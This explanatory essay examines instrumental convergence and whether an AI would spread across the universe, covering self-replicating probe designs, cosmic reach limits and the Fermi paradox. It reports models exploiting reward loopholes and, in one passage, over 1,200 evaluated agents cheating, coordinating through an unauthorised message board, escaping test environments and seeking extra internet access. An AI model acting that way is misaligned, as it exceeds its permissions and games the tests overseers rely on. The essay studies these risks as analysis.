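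The third agent wants as many resources as possible but discounts the future at 1 per cent a year, so something it obtains in *t* years is worth e^(−0.01*t*) of its value today. A probe sent to a star 8.5 light-years away would deliver about 92 per cent of the star's value if it travelled at almost the speed of light, and 43 per cent at a tenth of that speed. For a galaxy 2.5 million light-years away, about the distance of Andromeda, the figure is at most e^(−25,000), a decimal point followed by more than 10,000 zeros. Multiplying by Andromeda's roughly one trillion stars would remove only 12 of those zeros.

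Bostrom explains why discounting alone wouldn't keep such an impatient agent close to home. The agent cares little today about a star it could reach 100 million years from now, but it cares equally little about the resources it would use to launch the probe then. Suppose a probe uses resources worth *c* at launch, and the star is worth *b* on arrival 8.5 years later. Launching is worthwhile if 0.92*b* is greater than *c*, and this is equally true in every century. The agent could therefore cross the Milky Way in short hops, each worthwhile at the time of launch. It would have no reason to leave the galaxy, because a single trip to Andromeda takes millions of years whenever it begins.

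| Goal | What more resources add | How far the agent would spread |
|---|---|---|
| As much as possible, no discounting | The same amount each time | Wherever the gain exceeds the cost |
| 1,000 paperclips, resources cost nothing | Smaller and smaller gains in confidence | Possibly without limit |
| 1,000 paperclips, resources have a small cost | Less than they cost after a few checks | Hardly at all |
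| As much as possible, discounted at 1 per cent a year | Most of a nearby star's value, almost none of another galaxy's | Through its own galaxy, star by star |

An AI would therefore expand across the universe if its goals always benefited from more resources, gave weight to the distant future and gave it little reason not to take more. One such goal among several is enough. If an AI cares mostly about curing a disease and very slightly about the number of paperclips, it will turn to making paperclips once it has cured the disease, unless this conflicts with another of its goals. An AI with a limited goal could also expand if it had to protect its achievement forever, since distant copies and stockpiles would help guard against loss.

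Even an agent with an open-ended goal might not seek ever more matter and energy. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped because, for instance, it has made a binding commitment or worries that the technology would endanger its own stability. It could have that worry about self-copying probes, because a probe many light-years away would be hard to correct if its goal changed.

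### Are random goals a good guide?

Something can be useful to an agent without being worth the effort of getting it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk. Bostrom infers that agents would pursue resources from the claim that resources would be useful to them, but usefulness alone is not enough to predict what an AI will do.

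The philosopher Gallow tests the second claim by imagining a superintelligence whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He models these desires by giving each way the world could turn out a random score. The scores are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to be above that average as below it. He proves that in any one-off decision between two options, the superintelligence is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. For example, it is as likely to prefer mining an asteroid as leaving it alone.

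He does find three biases. Such an agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. In many decisions, it is more likely than not to keep its present desires. It also tends to prefer actions that lead to more choices later, much as Turner and colleagues found. For example, if it can take one prize today or wait and choose from 99 others, the chance that it most wants today's prize is only 1 in 100.

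But having more choices later is different from surviving or growing rich. Gallow describes a game in which the player can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which five times out of six leads to another round with the same choice. An agent with random desires would often prefer the roulette because it allows more possible futures.

His results differ from the earlier theorems partly because his agent may care how it reaches an outcome. An AI that wants to calculate the digits of π might also dislike interrupting its work to collect atoms. The agent in the regional model cannot have such a preference, because it scores only the final state of each region.

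The obvious reply is that nobody will build an AI with random desires. Such desires would nearly always be bizarre, such as a preference for worlds in which the AI has taken an odd number of steps. Companies train AI to achieve results, such as profits or working software, and money and computing power help with most of these. Goals that lead an AI to seek resources could therefore be common among those that training produces, even if they are rare among all possible goals. But this reply abandons the claim that made instrumental convergence so striking, that we could predict an AI's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its goals. The reply needs evidence about the goals of real systems, which Gallow also recommends seeking.

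Other philosophers question different parts of the argument. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that it needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts support the dangerous version. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, there is less reason to expect an AI to keep expanding for millions of years, because its goals might change along the way.

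### From seeking power to taking everything

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, grants that money would help him achieve many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that the theorems would have to show that a wide range of agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is a much stronger claim than that they generally seek power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power but don't destroy every competitor, since they may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

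Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI. He finds it unsurprising that an agent indifferent to humanity would treat it badly, but argues that designers would try to avoid that indifference. In the Bit Universe, they could give the human region a high weight. They could also cap the agent's utility, or have it penalize actions it estimates people would judge catastrophic.

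The high weight in the first remedy stops the agent from burning the human region for energy, but the agent still fills the region with 1s, because it values 1s. To make the region safe, the designers would have to specify what people want to happen there, and Yudkowsky's worry about squiggles is that nobody has a reliable way to put such a goal into a system. Limiting utility is more promising, because the first agent in the example above would no longer want ever more resources. The second agent's problem would remain, but a small penalty for using resources can solve it, provided that training can instil that penalty.

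Thorstad also objects that the theorems describe wise fools, machines clever enough to overpower humanity but with preferences as crude as counting 1s. Existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgments. Defenders can reply, citing the orthogonality thesis, that a system may understand a moral reason without acting on it. Wise fools are therefore possible, but Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show they are likely.

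### Do trained models maximise anything?

All of these theorems assume an agent that has a utility or reward function and chooses the best available strategy. Today's AI models do not start out as such agents. Thorstad distinguishes the function that developers reward during training from what the finished system works towards internally. A developer may reward a model for correct answers and end up with a large collection of habits that happened to score well, with no single quantity that the model tries to increase. The theorems would not apply to such a system, because it would have no utility function.

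Benson-Tilsen and Soares anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a system which only approximates a maximiser would still be very likely to strip a region of its resources if it were powerful enough and could work out how. This is plausible for systems that come close to maximising something, but it doesn't establish whether training moves models in that direction.

There are signs that reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, sometimes produces models that seek reward. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed language models in four kinds of game, each with a loophole that let a player earn reward in an unintended way. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. This is a form of reward-seeking, but it is far from a drive to acquire matter and energy, which would be useful to such a model only if they improved its score.

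### Tests on current models

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested directly for runaway behaviour in two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model did ten trials of each simple task, and each trial lasted 100 steps. In one task, the model had to keep a single level close to a target, much as a body regulates its temperature. Both models mostly succeeded. When they had to keep two levels near their targets at once, they often did well for a while and then drove one of them far too high.

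In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept increasing its dose, usually by five units at a time. By step 99 it was adding 325 units to a level that was already more than 10,000 above its target. In another task, Claude 3.5 Haiku had ten units per step to divide between two goals. Both goals had diminishing returns, and there was a penalty for imbalance. From step 11 it gave everything to the first goal, which finished with a total of 1,076, compared with 154 for the second.

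A true maximiser would not have behaved like this, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimiser. In the first task, adding 325 units earned 325 points, but the penalty for being so far above the target was about 110,000 points. Those losses were included in the model's input, and it continued anyway. One explanation they suggest, that models repeat patterns in their own recent actions, fits the steadily rising doses at least as well as a desire for more does. They did not report how often each failure occurred, and both models are far weaker than today's.

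*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) offers similar evidence from a simulated fishery, where groups of AI agents shared a stock of fish that could recover if they left enough in the water. Weaker models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, typically took more than 70 per cent in the first harvest and ran out within two months. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 took less than half and still had fish after 12 months. The overfishing looks like poor planning, because the more capable models showed more restraint. But their restraint is weak evidence of how much they would ultimately want, because an agent trying to catch as many fish as possible over the long run would also let the stock recover.

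The clearest case of resource-seeking so far came from OpenAI's evaluations. METR, an independent evaluator, and the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated the case in August 2026. More than 1,200 AI agents had received tasks that, by accident, had no legitimate solution. The agents set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating, and hundreds broke out of their test environments. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said the agents had worked hard to get better internet access because they thought it might be generally useful to the group. Nobody had told them to do this, so it is roughly the instrumental convergence that Omohundro predicted.

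The agents' task was still limited. An agent that seeks only enough resources to finish a job and one that seeks resources without limit would both start by taking whatever helps. To tell them apart, researchers would have to let the agents complete a task, leave more computing power within reach with some penalty for taking it, and see whether they kept taking it.

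## Could machines physically spread across the universe?

An AI that wanted every star it could get would still need a way to reach them. The most detailed plan comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) in *Eternity in six hours*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They asked whether humans, rather than an AI that had escaped human control, could settle other galaxies, because if humans could, so could any aliens who came before them.

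Their method, exploratory engineering, means designing things that known physics allows but nobody can yet build. The plan assumes that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that machines can take over any task people can perform. Armstrong and Sandberg do not predict that anyone will carry out the plan, and they think a human society is unlikely to devote itself so completely to one goal. A maximiser would have no such difficulty, so the plan matters for AI too, but it doesn't show how likely such a maximiser is.

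### A 30-gram replicator

Moving a fleet of settlers between galaxies would take far too much energy, so Armstrong and Sandberg's plan uses von Neumann probes. They call the part that lands and copies itself the replicator, and the whole craft, including the rocket and other equipment, the probe.

The upper limit for the replicator comes from a 1980 design by the engineer Robert Freitas. It would weigh 500 tonnes and need 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it would gather fuel slowly. At the other extreme, a proposed molecular assembler would weigh less than a bacterium, but nobody knows how to build one.

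Between these limits, Armstrong and Sandberg use examples from nature to estimate a replicator's mass. An acorn weighing one gram is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns. A replicator on an asteroid would have a harder task, since it would have to move around and extract metals from rock, but centipedes and plant roots already do similar things. They settle on 30 grams for the replicator, including manipulator arms and an AI to control them. Storing the AI would take up little of that mass, since DNA holds about 9 × 10^20 bits per gram, enough to record the connections of a million human brains at 100 terabytes each.

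The 30-gram figure is a judgement rather than a calculation. An acorn needs air, water and usually soil that other organisms have made fertile, and it doesn't build anything like a computer or a rocket. The 500-tonne limit is better supported because Freitas worked out each stage of replication.

### Taking Mercury apart

The energy for the launches would come from a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting a star and capturing much of its light. Most of the swarm would be thin mirrors that concentrate sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, it would have to cover about 4.2 × 10^22 square metres. If half of Mercury's mass went into mirrors, there would be 3.9 kilograms for each square metre, enough for an iron sheet half a millimetre thick.

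Work would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They would power machines that dig up material and throw it into space, where a factory would turn it into collectors that beam energy back to the mine. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- a third of the sunlight reaches the mine as usable energy
- a tenth of that energy lifts material off the planet, at about nine megajoules per kilogram
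- half of the material is suitable for collectors
- it takes five years to turn material into collectors and move them into orbit.

On these figures, the first square kilometre of collectors would lift about 33 kilograms of material a second. In five years, that would supply enough to build roughly 670 square kilometres of collectors, which would power much faster mining. Because of this feedback, Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the loss in the last four years.

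Heat would make that final burst difficult. If a tenth of the energy lifts material, the other nine tenths are about 80 megajoules per kilogram, roughly ten times what it takes to vaporise iron. Most of the processing would therefore have to happen away from Mercury, or the mining would have to slow down. Armstrong and Sandberg mention only the problem of cooling the core. Slower mining would hardly affect the plan, because even a thousand years is short compared with a journey between galaxies.

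### Six hours of sunlight

Rockets would use most of their fuel to accelerate the rest, so fixed launchers would fire the probes. One candidate is the coilgun, which accelerates an object with magnetic fields. Even accelerating at a million times Earth's gravity, a probe would need a barrel about 6 million kilometres long to reach 80 per cent of the speed of light. Lasers or particle beams could push probes without a barrel.

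A probe has to carry its own means of stopping, and this determines its mass. The rocket equation for speeds near that of light gives the ratio of the mass before braking, *m*₀, to the mass that arrives, *m*₁:

*m*₀ / *m*₁ = exp[artanh(*v*/*c*) / *k*]

Here *v* is the speed the probe has to lose, *c* is the speed of light, and *k* measures how much push the rocket gets from its fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate *k* at 0.0843 for nuclear fusion. To stop from 80 per cent of light speed, a fusion probe must start out about 450,000 times as heavy as its replicator. For a 30-gram replicator, that is 13.6 tonnes, which they round up to 15.

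The energy needed for the fusion plan follows in four steps:

1. At 80 per cent of light speed, a 15-tonne probe has a kinetic energy of 9 × 10^20 joules.
2. There are 762 million galaxies within reach at that speed. Two probes for each, in case one is lost, makes 1.52 billion probes, with a total energy of 1.37 × 10^30 joules.
3. The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10^26 watts. The swarm turns a third of this into usable power, and the launchers pass on half of that, leaving 6.3 × 10^25 watts for the probes.
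4. Dividing the total energy by this power gives about 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

The six hours are a measure of energy rather than a launch schedule, since launching every probe in that time would mean firing 70,000 a second. Armstrong and Sandberg also work out three other ways for a probe to stop. One uses no braking rocket and relies on the expansion of space to slow the probe, which would suit only probes sent to the most distant galaxies.

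| Braking | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Probe mass with a 30-gram replicator | Galaxies within reach | Solar energy needed, 30-gram replicator | Solar energy needed, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
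| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The last column matters most if the 30-gram replicator turns out to be impossible. With a 500-tonne replicator, each fusion probe would weigh about 250 million tonnes, nearly all of it for braking. The Sun could still supply enough energy for the launches in 11,400 years. The six-hour figure therefore depends on miniaturisation, but one star could power the project even without it.

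Once a probe reached another galaxy, its replicator would build a new swarm there and send slower probes to the surrounding stars. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that two or three generations of replicators would be enough to reach nearly every star.

### Why most galaxies are out of reach

Even a perfect spacecraft could not reach most of the galaxies astronomers can see, because space is expanding and the expansion is speeding up. Gravity holds the Milky Way and its neighbours together in the Local Group, which has about 55 galaxies, but more distant groups are moving away.

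The philosopher Toby Ord explains the resulting limit in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). He measures distance on a map of the galaxies as they are today. Light travels at a constant speed, but as space stretches, each light-year it travels covers less of that map. The expansion of space will eventually double the distances between far-apart galaxies about every 12 billion years. If it already did, light leaving Earth now would cover about 8.7 billion light-years of today's map in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next 12 billion and 2.2 billion in the 12 billion after that. Each distance is half the previous one, so the total would never exceed 17.3 billion light-years.

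Space is expanding slightly faster now than this simple version assumes, and Ord puts the true limit at 16.5 billion light-years. The region within that limit, called the reachable universe, contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe.

A spacecraft could reach less of the universe than light can. At a steady half of light speed, it could travel half as far, so the region within its reach would have an eighth of the volume. At a tenth of light speed, it could reach only a thousandth of the matter that light can. Below about 0.2 per cent of light speed, it might never leave the Milky Way.

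Coasting reduces the distance further, because expansion also slows a moving spacecraft relative to the galaxies it passes. A probe launched at 80 per cent of light speed would slow to about 55 per cent by the time the distances between galaxies had doubled. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast all the way, so those launched at 50 per cent of light speed reach about 4 billion light-years, compared with 8.25 billion for a craft that kept up its speed. A probe could go farther by stopping at galaxies along the way to refuel, but every stop would take time and require another launch.

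The reachable region also shrinks. About three galaxies pass out of reach every year, or one part in 5 billion of the region's total volume. Waiting a million years would put about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies out of reach, and waiting a billion years would put 20 per cent out of reach. In about 150 billion years, only the Local Group would remain within reach.

A civilisation travelling at light speed, or at a constant fraction of it, could reach half of the galaxies available to it within 30 billion years and 90 per cent within 60 billion. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, so an AI could start spreading quickly and still take several times the universe's present age to finish.

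"Tiling" also exaggerates how much of this space an AI could use. According to Ord, 98 per cent of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or very thin gas between galaxies. Unless an AI found a way to use this matter, its structures would be clustered around stars, with almost nothing in between.

All of these limits assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Physicists describe dark energy by the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, *w*, which is −1 if the density is constant. In 2021, Ord reported that measurements put *w* within about 10 per cent of −1. The reachable universe is still finite if *w* is between −1 and −1/3. The number of reachable galaxies would be unlimited if *w* were above −1/3, and the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms if *w* were below −1.

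### Dust and fuel

Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and the efficiency of the braking rockets the weakest parts of their design. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram would strike with the energy of a grenade, the most they assume a probe can survive. They calculate how many probes to launch so that one can be expected to arrive:

*R* = exp(*dAρ*)

Here *d* is the distance, *A* is the probe's cross-section and *ρ* is the number of dangerous grains per unit volume. For the longest journeys at 99 per cent of light speed, *R* is 30.7, which the paper rounds up to 40 probes per galaxy. The paper gives the greatest distance in one place as 4.09 megaparsecs (about 13 million light-years), but its table and the value of *R* both require 4.09 gigaparsecs (about 13 billion light-years).

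Because the amount of dust is in the exponent, ten times as much dust would raise *R* to the tenth power. At 99 per cent of light speed, 31 probes per galaxy would become more than 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg think this much dust could make it hard to leave the Local Group, but their formula gives a much smaller increase for slower probes. At 80 per cent of light speed, *R* is below 2, so ten times the dust would increase it to at most 1,024. Launching that many fusion probes to each galaxy would take about four months of solar energy instead of six hours.

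The probe's cross-section is a more serious problem. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can fold up to present only one square centimetre to the dust. A 15-tonne fusion probe that thin would be 150 kilometres long if it had the density of water. A probe with ten times the cross-section would hit ten times as much dust, so a realistic fusion probe would need shielding. They suggest a disposable shield flying ahead to ionise the grains and a magnetic field to deflect them, but their calculation includes neither.

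Small losses of rocket efficiency also make the probes much heavier. For fission, they assume that engineers can extract 90 per cent of the energy theoretically available, while current reactor designs could reach just over 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, the probe would weigh about 3,400 tonnes instead of 31. If the fusion rocket were half as efficient as they assume, its probe would weigh about 3,000 tonnes, and the energy required would rise from six hours of the sun's output to seven weeks. Because seven weeks is still a short time, the conclusion is more robust than the individual designs.

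The fuel would also have to last the journey. The fusion reaction used to estimate efficiency burns tritium, half of which decays every 12 years, so the probe would need to make tritium on arrival or use another fuel. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so only a seventh of it would remain after a two-billion-year journey.

Some of their other assumptions are cautious. They ignore cosmic expansion, which would slow the probe and leave less speed for the rocket to remove. They also leave out magnetic sails, which would brake against a galaxy's magnetic field without using fuel. If such sails worked at these speeds, the rocket would have much less braking to do.

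### Can a small machine make every part it needs?

Engineers use "closure" to mean a replicator's ability to supply everything its copy requires. The replicator has to find every material, collect more energy than it uses, and carry complete instructions. If there is even one essential part it cannot make, its descendants will stop multiplying when the supply of that part runs out.

Computer chips are the hardest part for a self-copying machine to make. Andreas Hein, an engineer who studies interstellar travel, and his colleague Olivia Borgue have proposed a probe that would copy about 70 per cent of its own mass and carry the chips, solar cells and circuits for its copies from home. It would be easier to build than a full replicator, but if it left with chips for 1,000 copies, it could have at most 1,000 descendants, no matter how much rock it found.

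The chips needed to run an AI would also add mass. Hein (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization*, estimated the mass of a probe with roughly the computing power of a human brain, built with technology he expected by 2050 to 2060. The computers would weigh 40 tonnes, the solar cells 100 tonnes, and the radiators that get rid of waste heat another 100 tonnes. Other equipment brings the total to 260 tonnes, nearly 9 million times the mass of the 30-gram replicator.

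The human brain shows that far lighter computers are possible, but even a brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, almost 50 times as much as the whole replicator. A seed could instead carry its main AI as stored data and run it only after building a large enough computer. Until then, a much simpler controller would have to find materials and build that computer. Hein's probe would fit within the 500-tonne limit, but it would leave only 240 tonnes for mines, furnaces and factories.

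Alex Ellery, a space engineer at Carleton University in Canada, argues in his 2022 article *Self-replicating probes are imminent* that such a machine is near. Mining robots, drills and assembly arms, he reasons, are all arrangements of electric motors controlled by electronics, so a machine that can print motors and electronics from local materials could build all of them, as well as a copy of itself. To make it easier for the machine to produce all its own parts, Ellery restricts the design to a short list of materials available from asteroids, such as iron, nickel, aluminium, glass and silicone.

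To get around the chip problem, Ellery proposes going back to vacuum tubes, the glass devices that computers used before transistors. Tubes need only a handful of materials, including tungsten and nickel, and can be made in much less demanding conditions than chips. But they are bulky. A leading AI chip has more than 100 billion transistors, and 100 billion tubes of one gram each would weigh 100,000 tonnes. To save space, he proposes replacing digital processors with analogue circuits that work as neural networks.

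The hardware is much less advanced than the argument. By 2022, Ellery's group had:

- melted aluminium alloy with concentrated sunlight and combined it with silicone plastic, a step towards printing both in one part
- built a prototype electric motor with 3D-printed parts and wound coils, which still required some assembly by hand
- used an earlier printed motor to move two hinged panels, as a simple demonstration of self-assembly.

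The group had not yet printed the vacuum tubes. *Cosmic Clue*, an article about Ellery's work, reports that his group has extracted aluminium from imitation lunar soil and printed it into working hardware. These steps are useful, but none has produced a machine that can make a copy of itself from rock. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), Ellery still called self-replication a near-term capability, not an existing one.

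Ellery's case is strongest as an argument that no physical law prevents a machine from making all its own parts, since living cells already do so. It is weaker as a forecast, because printing a motor does not show that one machine can make the bearings, insulation, sensors and cutting tools needed to build the printer, all to the required precision. Advanced AI might solve these problems much faster than his small group, but it would still have to build and test the hardware.

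### Copying errors and mutant probes

A machine that could make all its parts might still make them slightly wrong. These errors might build up from one generation to the next until the machines stopped working. Some errors might also produce probes that use other probes as raw material.

*Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019) simulated the second case on a network of stars in the Milky Way. The numbers of mutant "predators" and original "prey" sometimes rose and fell in cycles and sometimes settled at steady levels. Either way, large numbers of the original probes could survive throughout the galaxy, so predators were a poor explanation for the absence of alien probes.

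Three physicists at Yangzhou University in China thought this model left out something important. Foxes starve without rabbits, but a mutant probe could still mine asteroids. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, therefore gave the mutants their own source of growth:

d*x*/d*t* = *αx* − *βxy* − *Bx*

d*y*/d*t* = *δxy* − *γy* + *Ay* + *Bx*

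Here *x* is the number of original probes and *y* is the number of mutants. The originals copy themselves at rate *α*, turn into mutants at rate *B*, and lose members to predation at a rate that depends on *β*. The mutants gain members from predation at a rate that depends on *δ* and break down at rate *γ*. The new term, *A*, is the rate at which mutants copy themselves using material from asteroids.

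If *A* is greater than *γ*, the mutants multiply even with no prey. Once *y* exceeds (*α* − *B*)/*β*, the originals lose more probes than they make and eventually die out. The mutants keep growing exponentially, about as fast as the originals would have without mutation. Chen and colleagues conclude that mutation would change which probes fill the galaxy but would not prevent probes from filling it.

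Poor copying therefore does little to protect anyone in the probes' path. It would, however, threaten the AI that launched them, because the mutated probes might no longer serve its goal. The universe could end up full of competing machines, much as Arun suggested, instead of being tiled with structures that serve one purpose.

An AI that cared about its goal would therefore have good reason to prevent mutation. One way is to limit the number of generations of copies. If each act of copying had a 1 per cent chance of corrupting the goal, about 21 per cent of lineages would be corrupted after the 24 generations that Ellery thinks it would take to populate the galaxy, compared with 2 per cent after two generations. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs few generations because most of its probes fly directly to their targets.

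Another way is to store the instructions with extra bits that let a computer find and correct errors. Ellery's example is the Golay code, which encodes 12 bits of data as a 23-bit block and can correct up to three errors in each block. He would also keep several copies of the program and limit how many times a probe may replicate. Such codes protect instructions well, but they don't stop a worn tool from making a bad part. They also need a working computer to make the corrections, so a probe that stayed switched off for a billion years would have to keep radiation damage below the code's limit until it arrived.

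Chen and colleagues instead advise anyone who wants probes to spread against using a "kill code" that stops badly mutated probes from gathering resources. If the same system controls feeding and recognising other probes, one fault could affect both and produce mutants that eat only other probes. The population would then rise and fall in cycles or level off. Someone who wanted to contain runaway probes might prefer that outcome, but relying on a fault to cause it would be reckless.

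### How many probes would survive?

Kent Peacock, a philosopher at the University of Lethbridge, doubts that exponential growth would last. *Fermi and Lotka* (Peacock, 2018) starts from a pattern that the mathematical biologist Alfred Lotka found in scientific publishing. The share of authors with *n* papers was roughly 0.6/*n*², so most published very little and a few published a great deal. Peacock points to similar patterns in golf victories and company survival. He suggests that surviving a series of deadly threats follows the same pattern, both for species and for self-replicating probes.

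If the share of probes that survive *n* threats followed Lotka's formula, 0.6 per cent would survive ten and 0.006 per cent a hundred. Peacock says the idea needs more study. His evidence comes from people and companies, not spacecraft, and he does not derive the pattern from anything that happens to a probe in flight.

Heavy losses alone would not stop an expansion. With a survival rate of 0.6 per cent, an AI would need to launch about 170 fusion probes to each galaxy to expect one survivor. This would take three weeks of solar energy. Probes that arrived could replace the lost ones. Ellery argues more generally that expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail.

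Sending more probes helps only if they fail independently. If they all had the same hidden fault, such as a seal that always cracked after a million years in the cold, none would arrive. An AI could reduce this risk by sending probes to nearby stars first and improving the design as they failed. By Ord's figures, if these tests took ten million years, only about 0.2 per cent of the galaxies within reach would move out of reach in that time.

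## If expansion is possible, why does the sky look empty?

If machines built on Earth could spread through the galaxy, so could machines built elsewhere, and older civilisations would have had billions of years to launch them. Astronomers have found no trace of any, even though aliens seem likely to exist and to be able to spread. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who raised it at Los Alamos in 1950 when he asked his colleagues, "Where are they?"

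Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 turned Fermi's question into an argument that the Milky Way contains no other advanced civilisation. The Hart-Tipler argument runs as follows:

1. The Milky Way is about ten billion years old, so other civilisations could have arisen long before ours.
2. A civilisation has to launch only a few self-copying probes, because the probes build the rest.
3. At 1 per cent of light speed, probes would cross the galaxy in about ten million years, a thousandth of its age.
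4. Probes from any such civilisation should therefore have reached the Solar System by now.
5. Nobody has found one, so there was probably no such civilisation.

The strongest part of the argument is the timing. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) reports that most published estimates of the time needed to settle the galaxy are near ten million years. Even a hundred times longer would leave time to spare. The argument is weaker in assuming that someone would want to launch the probes and that people would have noticed them. A small dead probe on an asteroid could easily have escaped attention.

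### Accidents with superintelligence

A common reply to Hart and Tipler is that wise aliens might prefer to stay at home. Superintelligence weakens this reply, because machines may not do what their makers want. S. Jay Olson, a physicist at Boise State University, makes this point in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2017). Even if advanced aliens tend to be monks who have given up all worldly gain, one of them may design a superintelligence carelessly. Olson calls such accidents "potentially one of the largest observable phenomena in the universe".

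He takes his premise, instrumental convergence, from Omohundro and Bostrom, so the doubts about that thesis apply here too. But if civilisations do tend to build AI that spreads through space, some of it should be visible or already here.

Other writers have used AI to explain why the sky looks empty. Michael Garrett has proposed that AI is a "Great Filter", a step between lifeless matter and an expanding civilisation that almost nothing gets past, because AI might destroy civilisations before they settle other planets. This explanation is poor if the AI survives, because a superintelligence that had killed its makers would still have their planet and could launch probes itself. To keep the sky empty, AI would nearly always have to destroy its makers and then fail or stay at home. The explanation would work for an AI that still needed its makers to run the power stations, or for a pathogen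 that someone designed with AI's help.

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, tried to put numbers on this with the Drake equation. The equation estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy are detectable by multiplying seven factors:

- the rate at which stars form
- the share of stars with planets
- the number of habitable planets per system
- the share of those planets where life begins
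- the share of living planets where intelligence evolves
- the share of intelligent species that become detectable
- the number of years they remain detectable.

De Visscher assumed that AI was harder to reach than radio technology, but gave it a median lifespan of a million years, against a thousand for biological civilisations. AI was the dominant detectable intelligence in 48 per cent of his simulations of the Milky Way, and biological life in 16 per cent. The other 36 per cent had neither. When he gave both the same lifespans, AI still led by 48 to 29 per cent, but mainly because he counted every galaxy with both as dominated by AI. The simulations support the modest point that an extra danger on the way to AI need not make the galaxy quieter, if the AI lasts.

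### What follows from an empty sky?

Let *N* be the number of civilisations that built advanced AI early enough, and near enough, for its expansion to be visible from Earth or to have arrived by now. Let *p* be the chance that each of them produces visible expansion. If the cases are independent, the probability of an empty sky is

P(empty sky) = (1 − *p*)^*N*

| Chance of visible expansion, *p* | *N* = 1 | *N* = 10 | *N* = 100 |
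|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

Suppose someone thinks *p* is equally likely to be 5 or 50 per cent. If there has been one such civilisation, an empty sky favours the lower figure by less than two to one. If there have been ten, the ratio is about 600 to one, and if there have been none, an empty sky is no evidence either way. Nobody knows *N*, so an empty sky is weak evidence about AI.

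*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) infers from the absence of machines colonising the galaxy that machines will probably never become conscious and will remain tools. It overlooks that the sky would look the same if nobody else had ever built a machine, and that machines without consciousness could spread too.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, which fails if galaxy-wide engineering is impossible for everyone. Sandberg and colleagues allow for this in their treatment of galaxy searches. If *q* is the chance that such engineering is possible at all, the same reasoning gives

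P(empty sky) = 1 − *q*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]

With *q* at 50 per cent, the probability of an empty sky never falls below 50 per cent, even for a million civilisations.

### Perhaps nobody else is there

Sandberg and colleagues argue that the paradox arises from overconfidence about *N*. People usually put a single best guess for each factor into the Drake equation and get a large number of civilisations.

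Their toy example multiplies nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. If every factor takes its middle value of 0.1, one star in a billion has a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10^−44. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time. The average is still 100 civilisations, because a few very crowded galaxies make up for many sparse ones.

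The real uncertainty is much greater. Sandberg and colleagues judge that current science leaves the rate at which life begins uncertain by about 200 powers of ten. Putting this into the Drake equation gives an average of 27 million detectable civilisations per galaxy, but a median of only 0.32. They then calculated how different kinds of silence should change the odds:

| Evidence | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
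|---|---|---|
| Before looking at the sky | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 stars studied | 53% | 39% |
| No galaxy-wide engineering in about 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No interstellar settlement has reached us | 99.6% | 85% |

The third row assumes an even chance that galaxy-wide engineering is possible, and a 1 per cent chance that any given civilisation achieves it.

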